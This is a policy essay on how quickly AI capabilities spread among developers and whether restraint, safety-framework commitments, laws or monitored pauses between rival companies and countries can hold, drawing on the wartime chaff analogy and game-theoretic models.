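The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight models do better on public tests than on practical tasks. A developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on material close to a public test, which raises its score more than its general ability. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined jobs such as data analysis, which the best closed models handled fairly well. A customer who needs reliable work may therefore find the gap longer than three months.

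Comparisons of released models also leave out what companies have not released. If Anthropic had been using Fable 5.1 internally for three months before selling it, its lead over Moonshot would have been about five months instead of two. But Moonshot may also have had Kimi K3.1 Pro working for some time before releasing it. Leading American companies probably hold back more, so published lags are more likely to understate their lead than overstate it.

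For dangerous skills, tests can also understate the threat from open models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and an attacker might. An attacker also needs only a model good enough to break into a particular target, even if better models exist.

### The falling cost of a given score

A capability also spreads as it becomes cheaper to use. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. Since 2023 this cost has fallen by about 47 per cent every three months, or about 13-fold a year.

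In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on the hardest part of GPQA for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored roughly the same for $0.0004, about 725 times less (Tabarrok, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time, so this example is extreme. Estimates from earlier studies cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025) also vary widely, from a threefold yearly fall on one mathematics test to a thousandfold fall in token prices at some levels of performance.

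These are the costs of running a model, not of training one, and they affect who can use a capability after somebody has copied it. At Roodman's average rate, the cost of a given result falls by about three-quarters in six and a half months. If hacking follows the same trend as mathematics and science, an attack might therefore cost a quarter as much by the time an open-weight model matches a closed one at hacking. AISI's prices were consistent with this. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

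Cheaper AI helps the leading companies as well as those behind them. As Tabarrok points out, the leaders' models are becoming cheaper at any given level of performance, so a rival that matches last year's model may find that the leader now sells the same ability for less.

### Two results from September 2026

Individual achievements can spread much faster than whole models. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a very large number into its two primes. The record for factoring one of the published RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude.

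*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that the agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines. Factoring an 896-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much computation as factoring the 862-bit RSA-260, by the usual formula for the number field sieve, the standard method for numbers of this size. Weis may well have started before Lu announced his result, which would make Weis's work closer to independent discovery than to copying. Either way, Lu could have gained very little by keeping quiet, because the software was public, several companies sold capable agents, and a rival needed only spare chips and the idea to try it.

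How a capability spread is less clear in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, but that the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

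If Buckmaster is right, a rumour about which method looked promising was enough for OpenAI, with thousands of agents, to solve a famous problem in less than four days. OpenAI's account implies instead that two groups were independently close to a solution at the same time. Outsiders cannot tell from what the two sides have published which account is right. In either case, Buckmaster and Alpöge had only a short lead, and they could not have known how long it would last.

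The group competing with OpenAI seems to have kept some advantage from its understanding of the problem even after OpenAI published its own solution. On 20 November, more than ten weeks after OpenAI's proof became public, the group released a proof that needs no outside force, as Terence Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

### Why a lead can last

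Rivals' lack of computing power is probably the main reason they do not catch up completely. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

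A developer with ten times the computing power of its rivals can run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. It can also often benefit from the techniques its rivals develop, since it can read their papers and hire their staff. For these reasons Epoch AI doubts that Chinese and open-weight developers can make up for a tenfold difference in computing power, though it says the evidence is limited. A major breakthrough like reasoning models could change this.

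The leaders can also cut off distillation, the most useful route, by using a model only internally. If AI is making Anthropic's research about twice as fast, as METR concluded, a company that keeps its best model to itself may pull further ahead while its rivals learn only from older ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may also be able to train continually on user feedback, most of which never reaches the publisher of a downloadable model.

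But having more computing power has not guaranteed a leading model. Google has far more than Moonshot, yet it trailed Anthropic and OpenAI on Epoch AI's general index between February and October 2026. Its Gemini 4 Argon matched Claude Fable 5.1 on 13 October, about six weeks after Fable's release. Moonshot matched the same model only ten days later, though on a different index, Raschka's. Unpublished know-how presumably explains part of Google's delay, but companies also choose when to release a model.

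### How long a withheld capability stays exclusive

An AI model keeps working after a rival matches it, so its owner loses exclusivity but possibly nothing else. The rival's match matters for persistence, in Axelrod and Iliev's sense, only where the benefit depends on being the only one with the capability. One such benefit is the time defenders gain to repair software before attackers have an equally good model.

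If a rival takes L months on average to catch up, and its chance of doing so stays the same each month until it does, the chance that a capability is still exclusive after t months is e^(−t/L). The table applies this formula to some of the measured lags.

| Average time to catch up | Still exclusive after 3 months | Still exclusive after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability) | 24% | 0.3% |
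| 5 months | 55% | 9% |
| 6.5 months (hacking) | 63% | 16% |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | 72% | 26% |

Most AI capabilities seem to be close to the persistence of 0.1 a year at which Axelrod and Iliev's model favours immediate use.

However, these lags began when a company released a model, which rivals could then study and train on its answers. They are better evidence of how long an advantage lasts after a company reveals it than of how long a secret one lasts. An advantage should last longer if nobody outside the company knows about the capability, unless rivals are already working towards it.

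The best evidence on a withheld model comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted to selected defenders in April 2026. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar skills had arrived. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's scores of 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview broadly support their claim. The restriction therefore kept the capability out of general circulation for about five months, during which the selected defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That head start was useful, but too short for an owner hoping to keep the capability in reserve for years.

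*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open-weight models already made restricting Mythos pointless. This was premature, because testers at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, found that GLM-5.2, released that month, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By September, Uren's claim was much closer to being true.

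Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, another leading developer, hardly lasted. In the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored only three points lower on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI could not have trained GPT-5.5 in response, so the two companies must have been developing similar capabilities at the same time.

The same thing happened with chaff, though the British did not find out until October 1942. AI developers can look up the scores of a rival's models on the day of release, but they know much less about its unreleased models.

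## Whether restraint between AI developers can hold

Chaff stayed unused over Europe until July 1943 because several conditions held at once. Retaliation with chaff would have hurt whichever side used it first. Only two sides had to refrain, and for much of the time neither expected to gain much by starting. Neither could benefit from chaff in secret, because the strips had no effect until they were dropped. Each side could also believe that the other either lacked chaff or was holding it back. The British ended the restraint when they concluded that they would gain far more from its use than they would suffer. Most of these conditions are weaker for AI developers, and some are missing.

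### Who a rival's reply would hurt

The British government was responsible for the towns that German chaff would have endangered. When a competitor copies an AI developer's hacking model, most of the harm falls on others, such as the hospitals and water suppliers that criminals attack, and they have no say in the model's release.

Under the rule for copying, a company that considers only itself will therefore release too much. Suppose a release would earn a company 10 and raise the chance of a rival's release by one half. The rival's release would do harm of 100, but only 4 of that would fall on the company. The company's expected loss is 2, which is less than the 10 it would earn, so it releases the model. A government that counted everyone's losses would weigh the 10 against an expected loss of 50 and hold the model back.

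Companies have more reason to be careful with a capability that threatens them too. This may help explain why Anthropic and OpenAI kept their methods for attacking cryptography to themselves, though they also had the government's wishes and their reputations to consider.

### Profiting while holding back

A government that held chaff back could not use it, and Britain lost more bombers each week it waited. An AI developer can keep a model off the market and still use it internally. It gives up the sales, but its rivals cannot tell how much it gains from internal use.

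Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make the model safe.

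Keeping models internal would protect the public from criminals who might misuse them, but it would do little to slow a race between developers. A developer could still use its internal models to help build their successors, and its competitors would have to guess how far ahead it was.

AI developers also have more to gain from going first than air forces did with chaff. A new model can bring in revenue from the day of its release, and if AI speeds up research, an early lead may grow. In November 1942 Bomber Command did not even ask for chaff, but companies preparing to sell shares are unlikely to wait as patiently to release a model that customers want.

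Quick copying should in theory make restraint easier, because a developer that releases a capability first has an advantage only until its rivals catch up. But this deters a developer only if it would be worse off once everyone had the capability than if nobody did. A company that expects to sell its model profitably even after competitors have matched it doesn't have this reason to wait, and neither did Britain in 1943.

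### From two players to twelve

Only two sides had to refrain from using chaff over Europe, whereas at least six AI developers have models strong enough for their restraint to matter: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China. The group could be larger. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count twelve companies that have published safety frameworks, which are policies on the safeguards or delays a developer will adopt when its models reach certain capabilities.

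If each developer has a 90 per cent chance of refraining in a given period, whatever the others do, the chance that all refrain is 81 per cent with two developers (0.9²) but only 53 per cent with six (0.9⁶).

| Developers | All refrain for one period | All refrain for four periods | Reliability each needs for an 81% chance in one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 43% | 90% |
| 6 | 53% | 8% | 96.5% |
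| 12 | 28% | 0.6% | 98.3% |

The calculation understates the chance of restraint if developers tend to act together, for instance because they face the same laws. If all six always made the same choice, that chance would be 90 per cent. But one breach gives the others a reason to stop refraining, so the chance in later periods may be lower than the table shows.

Each developer also has less reason to hold back when there are more developers. With two, a developer that refrains faces a 10 per cent chance that the other will release the capability anyway. With six, the chance that at least one of the other five will release it is 41 per cent. If that developer publishes an open-weight model, restraint by the rest no longer protects much.

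Punishing a breach is also harder when there are more than two developers. In a two-player game, the injured player retaliates against the one who cheated, but a developer that answers a breach by releasing its own model also hurts the developers that kept their word.

### What developers have promised

Developers describe this problem in their own safety frameworks. Several have made conditional commitments, promising restraint that loosens if rivals do not match it.

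OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions limit how far OpenAI can follow a careless rival, but the rival still influences OpenAI's standard. Once several developers have relaxed their safeguards, each further relaxation may look too small to matter.

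Google DeepMind writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1*, from April 2026, that adopting certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." In 2025 the company had called the security of advanced models a collective-action problem, in which everybody would benefit from a shared effort but each has reason to leave it to others.

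Many people thought Anthropic had made a firmer promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, was the first framework of this kind from any company, and it committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. But the policy had an exception. As Williams and Freund explain, the original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

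In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. It argued that a pause by one developer alone would let the least careful companies determine how fast AI advanced, while the careful ones would no longer be in a position to study how to make it safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators got involved.

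Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the change abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous.

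Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the change but came to view it more favourably. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they thought an honest policy was better than a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and they regretted losing the signal that a real pause would have sent about the danger.

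Previously, Anthropic was to begin with strong safeguards and lower them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead. Two developers can both keep strong safeguards if they start with them and relax them only if the other does, but if each waits for the other to strengthen its safeguards first, both may wait indefinitely.

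An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as AI.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
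| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

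The promise to delay when in the lead is the most valuable, because it does not require anyone else to behave well. But it may rarely apply. OpenAI nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview within the same month, and Anthropic would need clear evidence that nothing similar was about to happen. The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive developer could prevent it from taking effect. Anthropic accepts that it will often not know which situation it is in, and says it might also pause in other circumstances.

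### Why promises are hard to believe

A promise of restraint is more convincing if breaking it would harm the party that made it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States might make such a promise to other countries. They worry that a rival government might attack first if it fears that the United States could use powerful AI to threaten its survival. They use "restraint" to mean not using AI this way, even if only the United States has it.

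One method Patell and Guest consider is "tying hands", which means arranging to suffer a penalty later for breaking one's word. For example, a president could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose credibility by breaking the promise. They warn that the gains from overwhelming power might be so large that a damaged reputation would matter little by comparison. The people in charge, or their aims, might also change before the promise mattered.

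Anthropic's change of policy shows both difficulties on a smaller scale. The company was willing to lose some trust because it thought falling behind would be worse. The people involved had also changed. Mowshowitz notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments.

Patell and Guest also discuss measures that would make an attack difficult or impossible, which would be more reassuring than a promise. The most effective may depend on technology that does not exist yet. But a rival may not need complete reassurance, because it may doubt that AI can give anyone such power, that the United States is close to having it, or that the Americans would use it in this way. Even modest evidence of restraint could then prevent a war. This is more encouraging for governments trying to avoid an attack than for companies, which need to know whether a competitor is about to release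 a better model.

### Asking for a law

If no company can slow down alone, a government could require all of them to do so. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law for the leading developers. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.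 Amodei opposes a general pause.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the best American models' lead over Moonshot's in the autumn of 2026, which was at most 64 days by Raschka's measure. If Chinese developers did not wait too, they might catch up each time the Americans waited. They would probably gain less than the full 60 to 90 days, because American developers could keep improving their models by other means.

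Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The objection has some force, because slowing every leading developer equally would tend to preserve their current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. Established companies can also afford outside evaluators more easily than newcomers can. But companies that sincerely wanted to slow down would also ask for a law, since they have said they cannot do it alone. The strength of the objection depends largely on whom the law would cover. Amodei's proposal targets the leading developers, so it would not directly burden small ones, though it could make it harder for one of them to become a leader.

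Britain had the kind of authority that Amodei wants to create. Harris could not use Window without permission, however many crews he was losing. If the United States and China each had this control over their own developers, six separate decisions would become two. In the earlier example, the chance that everyone refrained would rise from 53 to 81 per cent.

That assumes each government is as reliable as a company and can enforce its own rules. A government may also want the capability for itself, and an agency such as the NSA could stop companies from publishing or selling it while continuing to develop it in secret.

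### Does openness help?

Governments held back chaff partly because they had seen none from the enemy and could suppose that the enemy did not have it. Public reporting makes that assumption harder for AI developers, who learn from published scores what their rivals can do. A company that learns it is two months behind has a reason to hurry. A published result also encourages others to copy it, as DeepSeek did with OpenAI's o1.

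Rivals cannot make a bargain if they know as little about each other's reasons for holding back as Germany knew about Britain's. Conditional commitments need even more information. Anthropic cannot match or rely on its competitors' precautions unless it can find out what they are.

Whether restraint holds therefore depends in large part on what developers disclose. When a developer publishes a high score on a hacking test, competitors mainly learn what they have to beat. If it publishes evidence that it delayed a model or kept to a limit on training, they can check whether it is keeping its word. These two kinds of disclosure are sometimes hard to separate, because proving that a model is safe may involve showing what it can do. An independent evaluator can help by reviewing the confidential evidence and publishing only the conclusions, as METR did at Anthropic, but competitors then have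 to trust the evaluator.

### Inspecting without giving away secrets

Governments face a similar problem in arms control. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception* and found that two features strongly affect whether states can agree to limit them. One is how easily an inspector can distinguish military from civilian uses. The other is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, because inspectors examining a widely used technology may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

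A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an agreement on nuclear weapons requires close inspection of such plants. Governments have accepted these inspections, partly because they reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Anti-satellite weapons were harder to control. In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to include the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian, while the Americans feared that the Soviet Union could hide weapons on its satellites. Inspections might have settled these questions, but by the 1980s American officials thought inspections would reveal too much about other military and civilian systems, and the two countries never agreed on a ban.

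Vaynman and Volpe say a technology is in a "dead zone" when it is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They place AI there and expect attempts to control it to fail. They suggest that governments instead limit what states do with AI, since other countries can observe the effects, but those countries can respond only after the damage is done.

The restraint on gas in Europe was a limit on use, since neither side inspected the other's stocks. A similar limit could work for releasing AI models, because everyone can see a release. It would work much less well for using them for research inside a company.

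Vaynman and Volpe's argument is strongest against an agreement that bans military AI but allows civilian AI. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes an agreement that would ban all training above a certain amount of computing power. Governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres, keep track of new chips and restrict research that made training more efficient. Inspectors would need to distinguish training a model from running one, but not a military model from a civilian one. They could still learn secrets from the data centres, so that part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection remains. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other.

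Barnett concentrates on training because it is much easier to detect than running a model. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, it may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. Training normally leaves many copies on different machines, and even the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. An agreement that began after training would have to cover even small groups of chips.

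Limits on training also become less effective as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train now would take about 3,300 a year later at the slowest rate and about 170 at the fastest. If the trend continued, one chip would be enough after about eight years at the slowest rate and a little over two at the fastest. Barnett's plan therefore restricts research as well as chips, though research is harder to monitor.

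Nobody knows when it will become too late to impose such limits, so Barnett recommends starting early with measures that impose relatively little burden, such as tracking chips and exchanging information with rival governments. This argument is reasonable for light precautions but less convincing for burdensome ones, because an unknown deadline could be used to justify almost any restriction.

### How long a pause could last

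Even if two countries agreed to pause and kept their word, the agreement could become harder to sustain over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries and the rest from its own research. If only the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

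If both countries stop developing stronger models, the gap between them stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. A country that secretly resumes development late in the pause can therefore catch up faster than one that resumes early. The other country has to discover the programme and respond before its rival catches up.

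In Gan's model, a country values its survival at 1 and strategic control at 4. The two countries share control equally if both pause or both race, but if one advances and the other doesn't respond, the first takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if neither develops stronger models, 20 per cent if one does and 40 per cent if both do. Developing stronger models subtracts 0.8 from a country's total, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The same method gives 3.2 to a country that secretly advances and succeeds, 0.6 to the one it leaves behind, and 1.0 to each if they race, so the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

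Monitoring can remove the incentive to cheat, because if the other country discovers a secret programme in time, it resumes development too, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, cheating is worth 2.5 on average (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), the same as keeping the agreement. But as catching up takes less time, inspectors must work harder to keep the same chance of finding the programme in time. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to it.

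| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | What each has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until at least month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would agree to pause. A country that needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach could rely on the agreement only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because pausing would become safer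 and therefore more valuable.

Closely matched rivals have more difficulty restraining each other. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original cost of monitoring. The leading American companies are often less than six months apart. If the same reasoning applies to them, they would need very good monitoring to restrain each other, though a government can inspect companies on its own territory more cheaply than a foreign rival can.

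The dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the figures for survival and control. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a serious loss. At the level of monitoring in the table, a country that cheated would have a 32 per cent chance of being discovered. That makes cheating unattractive on average, but it might not reassure a government worried about its survival. Even with suitable monitoring, both countries could race, because each would do so if it expected the other to.

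A more dangerous race can make an agreement harder to enforce. In the wider scenario behind the model, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a country that discovered cheating early in the pause would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. Its threat to respond would therefore not be believable until month 6.1, after some safety research, and the agreement would be worthwhile only from then until month 10.4.

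The basic argument is more robust than the dates. An agreement that leaves both sides free to buy chips lets them prepare for its end. Gan takes the growth of computing power as given, but negotiators could limit it, as in Barnett's plan. Limiting it should make a pause last longer. Restraint over chaff came under similar pressure as the RAF grew and the Luftwaffe's bomber force shrank.

### What defenders can do with the time

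The value of a delay depends on what developers do with the time. Gan compares two 12-month pauses by the leader while the follower keeps racing. If the leader moves its research computing into safety work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent. If it uses all its computing to serve customers, the chance falls only to 71 per cent. These figures also depend on the scenario's assumptions, including that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes its programme.

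Secrecy made it difficult to use the delay over chaff to prepare a defence, and the German ban stopped most of the work on one. AI developers can give a model to selected defenders without publishing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. They can also warn people to replace a vulnerable system without explaining the weakness, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with cryptography.

One developer can begin a delay of this kind without an agreement with competitors, and the repairs made during the delay remain useful after a rival releases a similar model. But the rival's release sets a deadline for the repairs, and open-weight models have recently been only four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking.

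After a flaw is found, someone has to write a repair, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. In the meantime, attackers can study the repair to learn how to exploit systems that don't have it yet. The developer chooses who receives early access, and a small water supplier is less likely to be chosen than a large software company, even though it may need more time to prepare.
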